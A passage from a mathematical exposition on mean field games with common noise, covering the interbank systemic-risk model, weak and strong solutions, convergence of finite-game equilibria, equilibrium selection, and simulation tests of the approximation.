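mₜ₊₁ = 0.6 − 0.5mₜ ± 0.1,

with a plus sign for fine weather. Starting from 0.4, two fine evenings in a row bring out 45 percent of players on the second evening, while a wet evening followed by a fine one brings out 55 percent.

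In the long run, mₜ has a standard deviation of about 0.115. With 10,000 players, the actual share is typically within about 0.0055 of the path for that weather, and this falls to about 0.00055 with a million players. A constant prediction of 0.4 is typically off by about 0.115, however many players there are.

*Mean field games with common noise* formulates the general problem in continuous time. Each player's state X depends on the player's actions, an idiosyncratic noise W and a common noise B. Both noises are Brownian motions, which are continuous random paths whose changes over separate periods are independent and normally distributed. Finding an equilibrium takes three steps.

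1. Choose a candidate aggregate μₜ for every date t. It may depend on the common shocks up to t, but not on later ones.
2. Find the representative player's best strategy against this aggregate.
3. Hold the common shocks fixed and work out the distribution of the player's state, averaging only over the player's own noise. This distribution must equal the candidate.

The consistency condition is therefore

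μₜ = distribution of Xₜ given the history of B up to t.

Once the history of the shared shocks B is fixed, the players' remaining noise is independent, so the law of large numbers applies as before. If B has no effect, the condition reduces to the one for games without shared shocks. Averaging over B as well would mix distributions that never occur together, such as the crowds on fine and wet evenings.

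In linear-quadratic games, states follow linear equations and costs are quadratic. If players in these games interact only through the average state, the condition requires only that the average mₜ equal the expected value of Xₜ given the common shocks so far. *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (2026) uses this condition and proves that exactly one equilibrium satisfies it in the games it studies.

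### Weak and strong solutions

The condition above defines a strong solution, in which the common shocks fully determine the aggregate, so an analyst who had recorded every shock could calculate what the population was doing.

In a weak solution, the aggregate can also depend on something else. In the earlier game where staying home pays 0 and going out pays the share of others who are out, minus 0.4, everyone can go out in equilibrium or everyone can stay home. A public coin toss that has no effect on payoffs could decide between them. Given the coin, the aggregate is consistent with the players' behaviour. Given only the shocks that affect payoffs, a player is out with probability 1/2, although the share who are out is never 1/2. Weak solutions allow for this by requiring only that

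μ = distribution of X given both B and μ.

*Mean field games with common noise* needs the weaker definition to prove that equilibria exist. Without common noise, the proof requires finding one path of distributions that reproduces itself, but with common noise it requires finding a separate path for every possible history of B. The space of such collections of paths is too large for standard fixed-point theorems to apply directly. The proof therefore approximates the common noise with one that takes finitely many values, finds an equilibrium for that, and then makes the approximation finer.

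The aggregate's dependence on B can disappear in the limit. For example, suppose B is a random number between 0 and 1, and in the k-th approximation everyone goes out if the k-th binary digit of B is 1. B determines the aggregate for every k, but when k is large, knowing B to a few decimal places gives no information about that digit. In the limit, the aggregate behaves like a coin toss independent of B.

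Weak solutions exist under general continuity and growth conditions. If any two solutions driven by the same noise must coincide, every weak solution is also strong, because there are no different solutions for extra randomness to select between. The Lasry–Lions condition, under which crowding makes a state or action less attractive, guarantees this kind of uniqueness under some further assumptions. Common noise can sometimes create uniqueness by itself, which affects whether the equilibria of finite games converge.

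### Average reserves in an interbank market

Carmona, Fouque and Sun (2013), in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk*, give a model that is simple enough to solve exactly for any number of banks. The state Xᵢ of bank i is the logarithm of its cash reserves. Banks with more than the average lend to banks with less, and each bank also chooses a rate αᵢ at which to borrow from a central bank, or lend to it if αᵢ is negative. Over a short time dt, reserves change by

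dXᵢ = [a(X̄ − Xᵢ) + αᵢ]dt + σ(ρ dW₀ + √(1 − ρ²) dWᵢ),

where X̄ is the average of all n banks' states and a is the rate of interbank lending. W₀ is the common shock, with weight ρ, and Wᵢ is the bank's own shock. The squared weights add up to one, so σ² is the total variance of a bank's shocks per unit of time.

Adding up the equations for all the banks and dividing by n gives the equation for the average. The interbank loans cancel, because every loan is one bank's gain and another's loss. In equilibrium each bank borrows from the central bank in proportion to X̄ − Xᵢ, so those terms cancel too. If every bank starts at zero, the average at time T is

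X̄ = σρW₀ + σ√(1 − ρ²) · (W₁ + … + Wₙ)/n.

Each W has variance T at that date and they are all independent, so the variance of the average is

σ²T(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/n).

This is the same correlation floor as before, where ρ² is the correlation between two banks' shocks. When σ = T = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation never falls below 0.3, although the common shock accounts for only 9% of the variance in each bank's shocks.

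In this model, a bank defaults if its state reaches a fixed negative level, and a systemic event occurs if the banks' average state reaches that level. The average follows a Brownian motion, so the chance that it reaches the level by time T is twice the chance that it is below it at T. The table uses a default level of −0.7.

| | 10 banks | 100 banks | 1,000 banks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the average, ρ = 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.315 | 0.302 | 0.300 |
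| Standard deviation of the average, ρ = 0 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Chance of a systemic event, ρ = 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Chance of a systemic event, ρ = 0 | 0.027 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰⁸ | 0 |

Without common noise, the probability of a systemic event falls exponentially in the number of banks, as large deviation theory predicts, but common noise makes it level off at about 2%. For 100 banks, a model without the common shock would give a probability of practically zero.

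Interbank lending affects which banks default but not these probabilities, since a does not appear in the formula for the average. Without lending, each bank has about a 48% chance of default. Carmona and colleagues simulate ten banks with independent shocks and find that a high lending rate usually prevents any default, because it keeps the banks close to their average. But if the average itself falls to the default level, lending causes nearly all of them to default together.

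### Costs that converge although the average does not

In the model, a bank's costs depend on its borrowing rate α and its signed distance D = X̄ − X from the average. For one convenient choice of parameters, including a = 1, the cost is α²/2 − αD + 3D² per unit of time, plus D²/2 at the end. The −αD term lowers the cost when a bank borrows while below the average or lends while above it.

In the mean-field limit, we can try mₜ = ρW₀ as the path of the average. The bank's own state also contains ρW₀, so the common shock cancels when we subtract one from the other:

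dD = −(D + α)dt − √(1 − ρ²) dW.

Itô's formula, the chain rule for Brownian motion, gives the expected change in D²/2. For a bank that starts at the average and operates until T = 1, the expected total cost then works out as

(1 − ρ²)/2 + ½ · E∫(α − 2D)²dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The last term is never negative, so the best strategy is α = 2D, which makes it zero. Given the common shocks, D then averages zero across banks and the average reserve is indeed ρW₀. The candidate therefore satisfies the consistency condition, and it is a strong solution.

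For ρ = 0.3, the expected cost in the limit is 0.455. The exact equilibrium cost, from the formulas of Carmona and colleagues, is 0.410 with ten banks and 0.450 with 100, so it converges even though the average stays random. In this equilibrium, banks respond to current reserves. In a slightly different one, each bank takes the others' plans, as functions of the shocks, as given. *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* (2020) notes that both approach the same mean-field equilibrium.

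The common shock does not affect a bank's actual cost, which stays random because the bank's own shocks do not average out. For a given σ, a larger ρ lowers the expected cost because more of the noise moves the bank and the average together. The common shock therefore matters to a regulator who cares about systemic events, but not to banks that care only about their distance from the average.

Suppose each bank must also pay a levy equal to the square of X̄ at the end, perhaps to repair damage from booms and crashes. One bank among many hardly affects the average, so the best strategy in the limit is still α = 2D. The expected levy is 0.09 + 0.91/n, which converges to 0.09 as n grows. Replacing the average with its mean of zero would give a levy of zero.

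The actual levy remains random in the limit. It equals 0.09W₀², where W₀ is a standard normal variable determined by the common shock, so it is below 0.01 about 26% of the time and above 0.2 about 14% of the time. An analyst can therefore predict the levy reliably for each value of the common shock, but no single number will be close to the levy in most scenarios.

The same is true of the distribution of reserves. Averaged over all possible shocks, about 7.7% of banks in a very large system end below −0.7. The share is 3.6% if the common shock ends at zero, 15% if it ends one standard deviation below zero, and 40% if it ends two standard deviations below. Ren and Firoozi (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, compute default probabilities for particular paths of the market shock in a related model. In that model, the banks' risk aversion makes both individual defaults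 and systemic events less likely.

### How fast linear-quadratic games converge

In the interbank model, the difference between the average over n banks and its random limit has standard deviation √(0.91/n), or 0.095 with 100 banks. This difference shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate, but the limit itself still varies with the shared shocks.

Jian, Song and Ye (2023), in *Convergence Rate of LQG Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, prove convergence rates for the whole distribution of states. In their model, each player controls the speed of a one-dimensional state also subject to idiosyncratic and common noise. Each player's objective penalizes speed and the average squared distance to the other players. The starting states are independent and have slightly more than four finite moments.

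They measure errors with the Wasserstein distance of order p, for p between 1 and 2. Order 1 is the average-distance version used earlier, while order 2 gives more weight to players who are far from the rest. The errors shrink as follows:

- for the distribution of a single player's state at a given date, including the effect of the common noise, like n^(−1/2);
- for the distribution of states across the population at a given date, compared with its limit given the common shocks, like n^(−1/(2p));
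- for the largest such error over the whole game, like n^(−1/2) ln n if p is 1, and like n^(−1/(2p)) if p is larger.

With p = 2, halving the population error takes 16 times as many players. In one dimension, the more general theorem of Delarue, Lacker and Ramanan gives a rate of only n^(−1/9) for the largest error over the course of the game, so halving that error would take 512 times as many players. But their assumptions exclude quadratic costs, so neither result is a special case of the other.

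The faster rates are possible because each state in the linear-quadratic game is the sum of the common noise and a part that is only weakly correlated across players. Subtracting the common noise leaves a problem close to ordinary sampling. The theorem does not give the constants.

### What the random aggregate costs in information and computation

Conditioning on the common shocks makes the approximation accurate again, but the players' strategies must respond to those shocks. In the interbank model, a bank can follow α = 2D only if it knows the current average. Carmona and colleagues point out that the central bank would have to provide this information.

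Suppose one bank instead assumes that the average stays at its expected value of zero, and sets α = −2X. Since X = m − D, its borrowing rate differs from the best one by 2m, so by the cost formula its costs rise by ½ · 4 · E∫m²dt. For ρ = 0.3 this is 0.09, a 20% increase that does not shrink as more banks join. A bank that sees the true average with a delay of 0.1 loses only about 0.017. Without common noise, the loss from ignoring the average would be about 1/n.

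Small errors in measuring the common noise may change the equilibrium only slightly. In *Mean-field games with rough common noise*, Friz, Gasteratos and colleagues (2026) solve a linear-quadratic game for a given path of the common noise and prove that the equilibrium distribution depends continuously on that path. They use rough path theory, in which two paths can be close at every date and still count as far apart, so measuring the noise accurately at each date may not be enough to keep the change small.

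Common noise also makes an equilibrium harder to compute. Without it, an analyst solves one equation backward in time for the best strategy and another forward in time for the distribution of players. Both equations are deterministic, so the distribution follows a single path. If the weather can be fine or wet on each of 20 evenings, the distribution has about a million possible paths, one for each weather history. The strategy on any evening must also be optimal on average over all the histories that could follow.

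Sometimes the current distribution contains everything that matters about the past, so a strategy can depend on it instead of the full history. There may still be too many distributions to consider. If players can be in ten different states and each share is measured in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 possible distributions. The interbank model avoids this problem because only the distribution's average matters.

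Liu and Firoozi (2026), in *Infinite-Dimensional LQ Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, describe the same difficulty for linear-quadratic games whose states may include a whole history, for example when actions take effect after a delay. With common noise, the consistency condition becomes a coupled system of random equations, some running forward in time and some backward. They prove that this system has a unique solution for games of any finite length.

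They also note that a major player, whose influence does not shrink as others join, makes the aggregate random in much the same way. That player's shocks never average out, so the rest of the population's behaviour depends on the history of those shocks. An analyst who models a dominant firm separately from the average therefore still has to solve for a random aggregate.

### A fixed unknown that players can learn

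Common noise keeps producing new shocks, so knowing every past shock does not remove uncertainty about later ones. Other shared unknowns are fixed from the start, and players can learn them through repeated play. In the model of *Large strategic dynamic interactions*, a state is drawn at random once, and the players' types are independent given that state. After each period, everyone sees a public outcome that depends on the state and the population's actions.

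In the earlier game, staying home gives a payoff of 0.6 and going out gives 1 − M/c, where c is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. On the first evening, about 26.7% of players go out. Their payoff is either 0.467 or 0.733, so either the players who went out or those who stayed home could have gained 0.133 by doing the opposite.

Suppose c never changes and players cannot observe their own payoffs, but a public test each morning gives the right value of c with probability 0.75. Each correct test multiplies the odds on the true value by three, and each wrong one divides them by three. Once correct tests outnumber wrong ones by five, which takes about ten days on average, players assign a probability of 99.6% to the truth. The share who go out is then close to 0.2 or 0.4, depending on c, and hardly anyone regrets their choice.

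Kalai and Shmaya show that players in their equilibrium don't need to plan ahead. Each player only has to choose the best action for the current period, given the information so far. Players don't expect their own actions to affect the public outcome, so they have no reason to accept a lower payoff now to influence what others do later.

The expected number of periods in which players are badly wrong is also limited. If two states are equally likely at first, players always give the actual history of outcomes at least half the probability that someone who knew the state would give it. The expected logarithm of the ratio of the informed person's probability to the players' probability is therefore at most ln 2, however long the game lasts. By Pinsker's inequality, a period in which the players' probability for some outcome is wrong by d adds at least 2d² to this expected logarithm. The expected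 number of periods with an error of 0.1 or more is thus at most ln 2/0.02, or about 35.

Gradwohl and Kalai report a related result by Kalai and Shmaya: play eventually becomes predictable and hindsight stable, as if the players had learned to be independent. But players can learn a state through repeated play only if the state affects what they observe. If the only evidence about c came from people who went out, and everyone stayed home, nobody would learn anything about c.

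Learning also fails if the state changes too quickly. If chance picked a new c every evening, yesterday's test would be useless and the regret of 0.133 would persist. If c changes rarely, players can learn it again after each change. Kalai's *Learning and Stability in Big Uncertain Games* describes games with changing fundamentals in which only a limited proportion of periods are unpredictable. The model in *Large strategic dynamic interactions* does not yet cover shocks, and Gradwohl and Kalai list types that change over time as an open problem.

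### Players who distrust their probabilities

In all these models, players know the probabilities of the shocks or of the possible states. *Robust mean-field games under entropy-based uncertainty* (Delarue and Lavigne, 2026) studies players who have a reference set of probabilities but do not fully trust it. Each player plans against an imagined opponent, called Nature, who changes the probabilities to raise the player's expected cost. Nature incurs a penalty that grows with the relative entropy between the changed and reference probabilities, a measure of how different they are.

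For example, suppose a player's loss has a standard normal distribution under the reference probabilities. Nature's best response is to shift the mean to some value y, which gives a relative entropy of y²/2. If the penalty is γ times the relative entropy, Nature maximises y − γy²/2 by choosing y = 1/γ. With γ = 5, the player prepares for an average loss of 0.2 instead of 0. A larger γ means the player trusts the reference probabilities more.

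Delarue and Lavigne apply the same changed probabilities to the aggregate. Their consistency condition requires the aggregate to equal the distribution of a player's final state under Nature's probabilities. In the example, players therefore also expect the population's average loss to be 0.2. Delarue and Lavigne regard it as inconsistent to use the reference probabilities for the aggregate, because players would then be pessimistic about their own shocks but not about identical shocks to everyone else.

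The model covers distrust of idiosyncratic noise, not common noise. Players are independent of one another, and the aggregate is a fixed distribution. This distrust shifts the distribution in a predictable direction but does not make it random.

If the reference probabilities are correct, the average loss of a million players will almost certainly be within 0.003 of zero, not near 0.2. The equilibrium then describes the aggregate that players prepare for. An analyst who wants to predict the actual aggregate should apply the reference probabilities to the players' strategies. Delarue and Lavigne call the link to finite games subtle for a similar reason, since Nature's changes disturb the law of large numbers. They construct two types of finite game in which the mean-field strategy is an ε-equilibrium.

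In other models, players can also distrust the probabilities of common shocks. Minimising the expected exponential of a cost is equivalent to minimising the worst-case expected cost over alternative probabilities, with a relative entropy penalty for departing from the reference probabilities. The banks studied by Ren and Firoozi minimise such an exponential cost and face a common market shock, so in effect they guard against bad market shocks being more likely than the reference probabilities imply.

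## Whether equilibria of finite games approach the mean-field equilibrium

A mean-field strategy can be nearly optimal in a large finite game even if the players do something quite different. Predicting their behaviour therefore requires a converse result showing that the equilibria of the finite games approach a mean-field equilibrium as the number of players grows.

Proving that equilibria of finite games approach the mean-field equilibrium is harder than proving that a mean-field strategy is an ε-equilibrium. The ε-equilibrium proof starts from one known strategy and bounds what a player could gain by deviating. A convergence proof starts from unknown strategies that can differ between players, change with n and depend on every player's state, so the players' states may be correlated in ways that do not average out. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and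 the convergence problem in mean field games*, point out that the usual proof of propagation of chaos needs a rule of behaviour that stays the same for every n, whereas equilibrium behaviour changes with n.

Although ε-equilibria are easy to find, they do not show whether exact equilibria approach the mean-field equilibrium. Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2019) stress in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* that an approximate equilibrium may have no exact equilibrium near it, as in the earlier game where everyone picks 0.

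### What the other players can react to

In a game played over time, a strategy is open-loop if the player's actions depend only on the random shocks and the starting states. One player's deviation changes neither, so nobody else's actions change. Under a closed-loop strategy, actions depend on the players' states, so a deviation that changes one player's state can change what all the others do. A closed-loop strategy is Markovian if only the current states matter.

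Both kinds of equilibrium approach the same limit in the interbank model, but closed-loop strategies also let players punish one another. Suppose 101 players repeat the going-out game forever, and each evening of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.9. Every evening, a public draw picks 21 players to go out. They get 0.8 each and the others get 0.6, for an average of 0.642. A player who goes out without being picked gets 0.79 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.19 that evening. But if everyone reacts by going out with probability 0.4 on all later evenings, the deviator loses 0.042 an evening, or about 0.37 in total after discounting. This loss exceeds the gain, so nobody deviates, and the share who go out stays near 0.2 instead of 0.4.

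Threats to punish deviations can sustain an equilibrium with any finite number of players, as long as the players can notice when a single person deviates. In the mean-field limit nobody can notice this, so the equilibrium has no counterpart there. Lacker and Le Flem (2021) warn in *Closed-Loop Convergence for Mean Field Games with Common Noise* that such punishments limit how general a convergence theorem can be. Their model avoids the problem because private shocks to each player's state hide that player's actions.

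### Limit points of finite equilibria

One way to prove convergence is by compactness. In the one-shot going-out game, we can choose an equilibrium without randomisation for each n. The shares of players who go out lie between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of them converges. The limit of any such subsequence must be 0.4, because otherwise some players in large enough games along it could gain by switching. A bounded sequence with only one limit point converges to it, so the shares converge to 0.4. The argument needs no formula for the equilibria, but it doesn't show how fast the shares converge.

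*A General Characterization of the Mean Field Limit for Stochastic Differential Games* (Lacker, 2014) extends this reasoning to open-loop games in continuous time, with or without common noise. It replaces the share with the probability distribution of the aggregate's whole path. The proof has three steps.

1. Bounds on the players' efforts and states guarantee that some subsequence of these distributions converges.
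2. The consistency condition carries over to the limit.
3. If a player could gain by deviating in the limit, players in large finite games could also gain, which would contradict equilibrium.

Every limit point of the finite-game equilibria is a weak mean-field equilibrium, in which the aggregate may depend on randomness other than the common shocks. The finite-game strategies can differ between players and use all available information. They need only be approximately optimal, provided the average gain from deviating goes to zero as the number of players grows. Along any subsequence that converges to a weak mean-field equilibrium, the players' average expected payoff converges to its value in that equilibrium.

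Lacker also proves the converse, that every weak mean-field equilibrium is a limit of approximate equilibria. These theorems do not determine whether equilibria exist or whether there is only one limit point.

Lacker and Le Flem prove that limit points of closed-loop equilibria are also weak mean-field equilibria, again allowing common noise. They assume the action set is compact and that private noise can push a player's state in any direction. In their converse, players may also need to observe a common signal unrelated to their private shocks. They leave open whether Markovian strategies without such a signal would be enough.

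*Non-exchangeable mean field games with moderate interactions and common noise* (Djete, 2026) drops the assumption that players are interchangeable. A table of weights determines how strongly each player affects each other player. As the number of players n grows, a graphon replaces the table. A graphon is a function G(u, v) that gives the strength of the link between players with labels u and v, each between 0 and 1.

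Players in this model also react to crowding within a radius r, which shrinks as the number of players n grows. With states in d dimensions, the theorem requires nrᵈ to go to infinity, so that each neighbourhood still contains many players. For bathers on a narrow beach, where position has one coordinate, r can shrink like 1/√n, which leaves about √n neighbours. On a wide beach, where position has two coordinates, the same radius would leave a bounded number of neighbours on average, and their random variation would not average out.

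Djete proves that every limit point of approximate closed-loop equilibria is a relaxed mean-field equilibrium, in which players may randomise over actions. The average equilibrium payoffs also converge. Conversely, every relaxed mean-field equilibrium is a limit of Markovian approximate equilibria, so players in this setting need no extra signal.

### Monotonicity

If the mean-field game has only one equilibrium, compactness gives full convergence. The usual condition for this is Lasry–Lions monotonicity. Let c(a, m) be the cost of action a when the aggregate is m, and let m(a) be the share of players who choose a. The condition is that, for any two aggregates m and m′,

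Σₐ [c(a, m) − c(a, m′)] · [m(a) − m′(a)] ≥ 0.

Cardaliaguet and colleagues interpret the condition as meaning that players dislike congestion. In the going-out game, the cost of going out is the share of players out minus 1, and the cost of staying home is fixed. If x and y are the shares out under the two aggregates, the sum is (x − y)², so the condition holds. The condition fails in the game where the payoff from going out is the share of others who are out, minus 0.4. That game rewards conformity, its sum is −(x − y)², and it has equilibria at 0, 0.4 and 1.

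To see why monotonicity gives uniqueness, suppose m and m′ are both equilibria. Under m, players choose only the cheapest actions given m, so switching to the shares in m′ could not lower their average cost. Hence

Σₐ c(a, m) · [m(a) − m′(a)] ≤ 0.

The same holds with m and m′ exchanged. Adding the two inequalities shows that the sum in the monotonicity condition is at most zero. In the going-out game that sum is (x − y)², so x = y.

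### Rates from the master equation

Cardaliaguet and colleagues obtain rates of convergence for closed-loop equilibria, with or without common noise. In the n-player game, each player's expected future cost depends on the states of all n players, and the n cost functions solve a coupled system of equations. The proof's initial guess for each function is U(t, x, m), the cost from the master equation for a player in state x at date t when the other players' states have distribution m.

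The guess is nearly right. One opponent's movement changes m, and hence U, by an amount of order 1/n. Added over all opponents, these effects become an average over the population, which the master equation already includes. The equation leaves out second-order effects of order 1/n² each, which add up to order 1/n. The true costs therefore differ from the guess by at most C/n, averaged over the players. The bound for the players' paths is much weaker, of order n^(−1/(d+8)) for states in d dimensions.

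This step requires only that the master equation has a smooth solution. To prove that one exists, Cardaliaguet and colleagues assume monotonicity, smooth costs and periodic states, such as positions on a circle. Monotonicity is not needed if the game is short enough. But Lacker and Le Flem point out that a smooth solution implies a unique mean-field equilibrium. An analyst whose game has several equilibria therefore has to use compactness arguments, which usually give no rate of convergence.

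Bayraktar and Horikawa (2026), in *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control*, compare strategies in the finite game with the mean-field strategy. Players react to one another's actions as well as states and can control how strongly private and common shocks affect them, as when investors choose how much risk to take in their own projects and in the market. Each player is compared with a counterpart who faces the same shocks but follows the mean-field strategy. The result assumes open-loop strategies and a monotonicity condition suited to this setting. With n players, the expected squared difference between a player's actions and the counterpart's, added up over the game and averaged over the players, is at most C/n for some constant C.

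The interbank model helps explain this rate. With ρ = 0.3 and σ = T = 1, the same quantity is about 0.5/n, because banks in the finite game respond to the actual average reserve, which differs from its limit by an amount of order 1/√n.

### Random limits without a shared shock

Lacker gives an example in which the limit can be random even without common noise. Each player starts at position 0 and chooses a speed between −1 and 1 for two units of time, while private noise also affects their position. The payoff is the player's final position multiplied by the population's average final position, so each player wants to finish on the same side of 0 as the average. If the average is predictable, its final value must be 2 (everyone moves right at full speed), −2 (everyone moves left at full speed) or 0.

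In another equilibrium, the average ends at 1 or −1 with equal probability. The players stand still until time 1, when a coin toss determines their direction. Before the toss, the expected final average is 0, so every speed is equally good; afterward, moving with the crowd is best. None of the predictable equilibria ends at 1 or −1, so this equilibrium is not a random choice among them.

In the finite game, the players can use their private shocks in place of a coin. For example, they could all move right if their shocks in the last moments before time 1 add up to a positive number, and left otherwise. The sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many players there are. A player who watched the shocks could start moving slightly early, but would gain very little.

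The expected payoff is 1 in this equilibrium, compared with 4 if everyone moves in the same direction throughout and 0 if the average stays at 0. Payoffs can therefore converge to different values along different sequences of approximate equilibria, even though each player's influence vanishes in all of them.

Lacker contrasts this with populations whose members follow a fixed rule, where every random limit is a mixture of predictable ones. Strategic players differ because their best action depends on where the population will end up, and they have to act before they know.

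### Mean-field equilibria that finite games do not approach

Nutz and colleagues study a timing game similar to a bank run. Each depositor has a private signal that rises over time, and withdraws once the signal plus c times the share of others who have withdrawn reaches the interest rate. Each withdrawal makes staying less attractive for the rest, which is the opposite of monotonicity, so there can be several equilibria.

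For example, suppose that on a certain date each depositor has a 20% chance of a signal so bad that they withdraw whatever the others do, and a 20% chance of one so good that they stay whatever the others do. Everyone else withdraws once the share of others who have withdrawn reaches a personal threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The mean-field game then has equilibria with 20%, 50% and 80% withdrawn.

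When k depositors withdraw, each of them sees k − 1 other withdrawals, while those who remain see k. An equilibrium with k withdrawals therefore needs exactly k thresholds at or below (k − 1)/n and none between (k − 1)/n and k/n. Near withdrawal rates of 20% and 80%, one extra withdrawal causes no others, and large finite games almost always have exact equilibria close to both rates. Near 50%, one extra withdrawal would trigger three more on average, so exact equilibria are rare.

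An interval of that width contains three thresholds on average, so it is empty with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. The number of thresholds at or below k/n must also equal k. When k rises by one, that number rises by three on average, so the difference between it and k grows by two, and the expected number of values of k at which the difference is zero is one half. The expected number of exact equilibria near 50% is therefore about 0.05/2, or 0.025, whether there are a thousand depositors or a million.

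Nutz and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds throughout their model. A mean-field equilibrium is a limit of finite-game equilibria if one extra withdrawal triggers fewer than one further withdrawal. If it triggers well over one, the equilibrium can appear only as part of a random mixture, and the strength of the reaction limits its probability in that mixture.

In the borderline case, where one withdrawal triggers exactly one more, the mean-field equilibrium may or may not be a limit of finite-game equilibria. Whether a finite game has an equilibrium nearby can depend on chance variation in the signals. If it does not, withdrawals continue until they reach the next equilibrium. The finite-game equilibria with the fewest withdrawals can then converge to a mixture of two mean-field equilibria.

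### How noise selects an equilibrium

Delarue (2022), in *Mean-Field Games*, describes a game in which common noise leaves only one equilibrium. Each player starts at 0, moves at any speed for a time T, and loses half the squared speed per unit of time. At the end, the player gains their position multiplied by the average position, with the average clipped to between −1 and 1. With T = 2 and no common noise, the game has three mean-field equilibria, in which the average position ends at −2, 0 and 2.

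With common noise of any strength, there is exactly one mean-field equilibrium. The noise keeps moving the population average, so players respond to both its current value and the ways later shocks may change it. Averaging over those shocks smooths their response, which rules out a second equilibrium. Private noise does not have this effect in the mean-field limit because it averages out.

In the limit as the common noise goes to zero, the average ends at 2 or −2 with equal probability. It never stays at 0, because the players follow even a tiny early push in either direction.

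In a finite game, private noise can provide this push. *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* studies the average state in open-loop equilibria of n-player games, where private noise of size σ moves the average like a common shock of size σ/√n. With σ = 1 and 10,000 players, the shock has size 0.01.

The paper considers games in which the effect of the average on players' incentives is the derivative of a function called a potential. Once n is large enough, each finite game has exactly one equilibrium. The average state in that equilibrium solves a single imaginary planner's problem, with extra costs that vanish as n grows. Every limit point therefore minimises the planner's total cost, whereas a mean-field equilibrium only has to be a stationary point of that cost, where small changes have no first-order effect.

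In Delarue's game with T = 2, if the average moves at a constant speed v, the planner's total is v² + G(2v), where G(x) is −x²/2 for x between −1 and 1 and ½ − |x| outside that range. The total has its minimum, −0.5, at v = 1 and v = −1, and a local maximum, 0, at v = 0. If the average starts at 0.1 instead of 0, the total is −0.6 for moving right and −0.4 for moving left. There are still three mean-field equilibria, but only the one in which the average moves right remains as the common noise vanishes.

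The planner's total does not measure the players' welfare. Delarue includes another cost that depends only on the average. It is b if the average ends at 2 or −2 and zero if it ends at 0. One player in a large population cannot affect this cost, so the mean-field equilibria are unchanged. If b is above 1, everyone would be better off with the average at 0, but the limit still excludes that equilibrium.

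For almost every starting average, the minimiser is unique, and *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* proves that the finite-game averages then converge to one predictable path. In examples with several minimisers, the paper uses symmetry to show that the limit is equally likely to be any of them. Several of these examples have more than one dimension, which earlier results did not cover. The paper also proves similar results for vanishing common noise.

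Little is known outside such models. Delarue reports results for games with finitely many states, but most of these results also need a potential. For other games with several equilibria, compactness can show which outcomes are possible in the limit, but not which of them will occur.

### Estimating games with several equilibria

An analyst with data may not need to know how the players select an equilibrium. *Inference for Games with Many Players* (Menzel, 2012) studies one-shot games with finitely many actions, in which payoffs depend on an aggregate. Players are exchangeable before their characteristics are known, and they may choose among equilibria in any way. In each market, the analyst can tell from the aggregate which equilibrium the players are in, and the aggregate becomes easier to estimate as the market grows. The analyst can then treat the aggregate as known and study each player's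 choice as an ordinary decision problem.

This relies on a conditional law of large numbers like the one in the weather game, but conditioning on the market's limiting equilibrium instead of the weather. For example, if 10% of pupils smoke in the limiting equilibrium in some schools and 50% in others, the share of smokers in a large school will be close to either 10% or 50%.

Menzel also proves a central limit theorem with mixing. Given the equilibrium, the error multiplied by √n is approximately normal, with a variance that depends on the equilibrium. If pupils choose independently given the equilibrium, the standard deviation of the share in a school of 100 is 0.03 in the first kind of school and 0.05 in the second. Errors pooled across schools follow a mixture of two normal distributions, so a single margin of error would be too wide for some schools and too narrow for others.

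Players' information about one another affects the variance but not the possible limits. Suppose that near the 50% equilibrium, each extra smoker leads, on average, another half a pupil to smoke. If pupils know only how common smoking usually is, the standard deviation of the share who smoke is 0.05. If they know everyone's tastes, they respond to chance differences between schools. An initial excess of one smoker then grows to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the standard deviation doubles to about 0.10.

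Estimates of players' preferences from the limiting model are biased because the real game has finitely many players. Menzel derives a correction for this bias in games where players want to match one another. In his simulations, the corrected estimates of payoff parameters perform reasonably well with as few as 10 to 15 players.

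## Testing the approximation with simulations and data

Many of the bounds so far contain unknown constants, so an analyst cannot use them to decide whether 500 players are enough. The analyst can settle this for a given model by simulating the finite game, and can use data from repeated plays to look for shared uncertainty that the model leaves out.

### Variance against size

The analyst gives every player a strategy, such as the mean-field strategy, and simulates the game many times for each of several numbers of players, n. These should include the real number, since the approximation worked with 10 to 15 players in Menzel's simulations but needed over a thousand firms in one industry model. The analyst then calculates the variance of the aggregate across runs for each n and plots it against n, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A variance proportional to 1/nᵇ gives a straight line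 with slope −b.

Every run must draw all random quantities afresh, including shared ones. If the weather is fine in every run, the variance falls with slope −1 and the results don't show the effect of the weather. Payoffs must also depend on the share in the same way for any number of players. *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* (Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues, 2021) makes travel times depend on the proportion of vehicles on a road. Each simulated player stands for a fixed fraction of the real traffic, so a run with 100 players models the same road as a run with 10,000.

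The table shows the variance of the share who go out when each player does so with probability 0.4 overall. In the last row, the players' weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

| | 100 players | 1,000 players | 10,000 players | Slope from 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, equal weights | 0.0024 | 0.00024 | 0.000024 | −1.00 |
| Choices that follow the weather | 0.0420 | 0.0402 | 0.0400 | 0.00 |
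| Correlation of 0.001 between players | 0.0026 | 0.00048 | 0.00026 | −0.26 |
| Independent choices, unequal weights | 0.0146 | 0.0070 | 0.0041 | −0.23 |

A slope of −1 fits idiosyncratic uncertainty, and a plateau suggests shared uncertainty. A slope between −1 and 0 often comes from unequal weights, but the third row shows that a weak correlation can produce a similar slope while the variance is still approaching its plateau. Simulating 100,000 players would distinguish the two cases, because the slope from 10,000 to 100,000 is −0.04 with the correlation and −0.18 with the unequal weights. An analyst who knows the weights can also sum their squares instead of running the simulation.

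When outcomes are roughly normal, a variance estimated from R runs has a relative error of about √(2/(R − 1)). With 200 runs, this error is 10%, small enough to measure the average slope between 100 and 10,000 players to within about 0.06.
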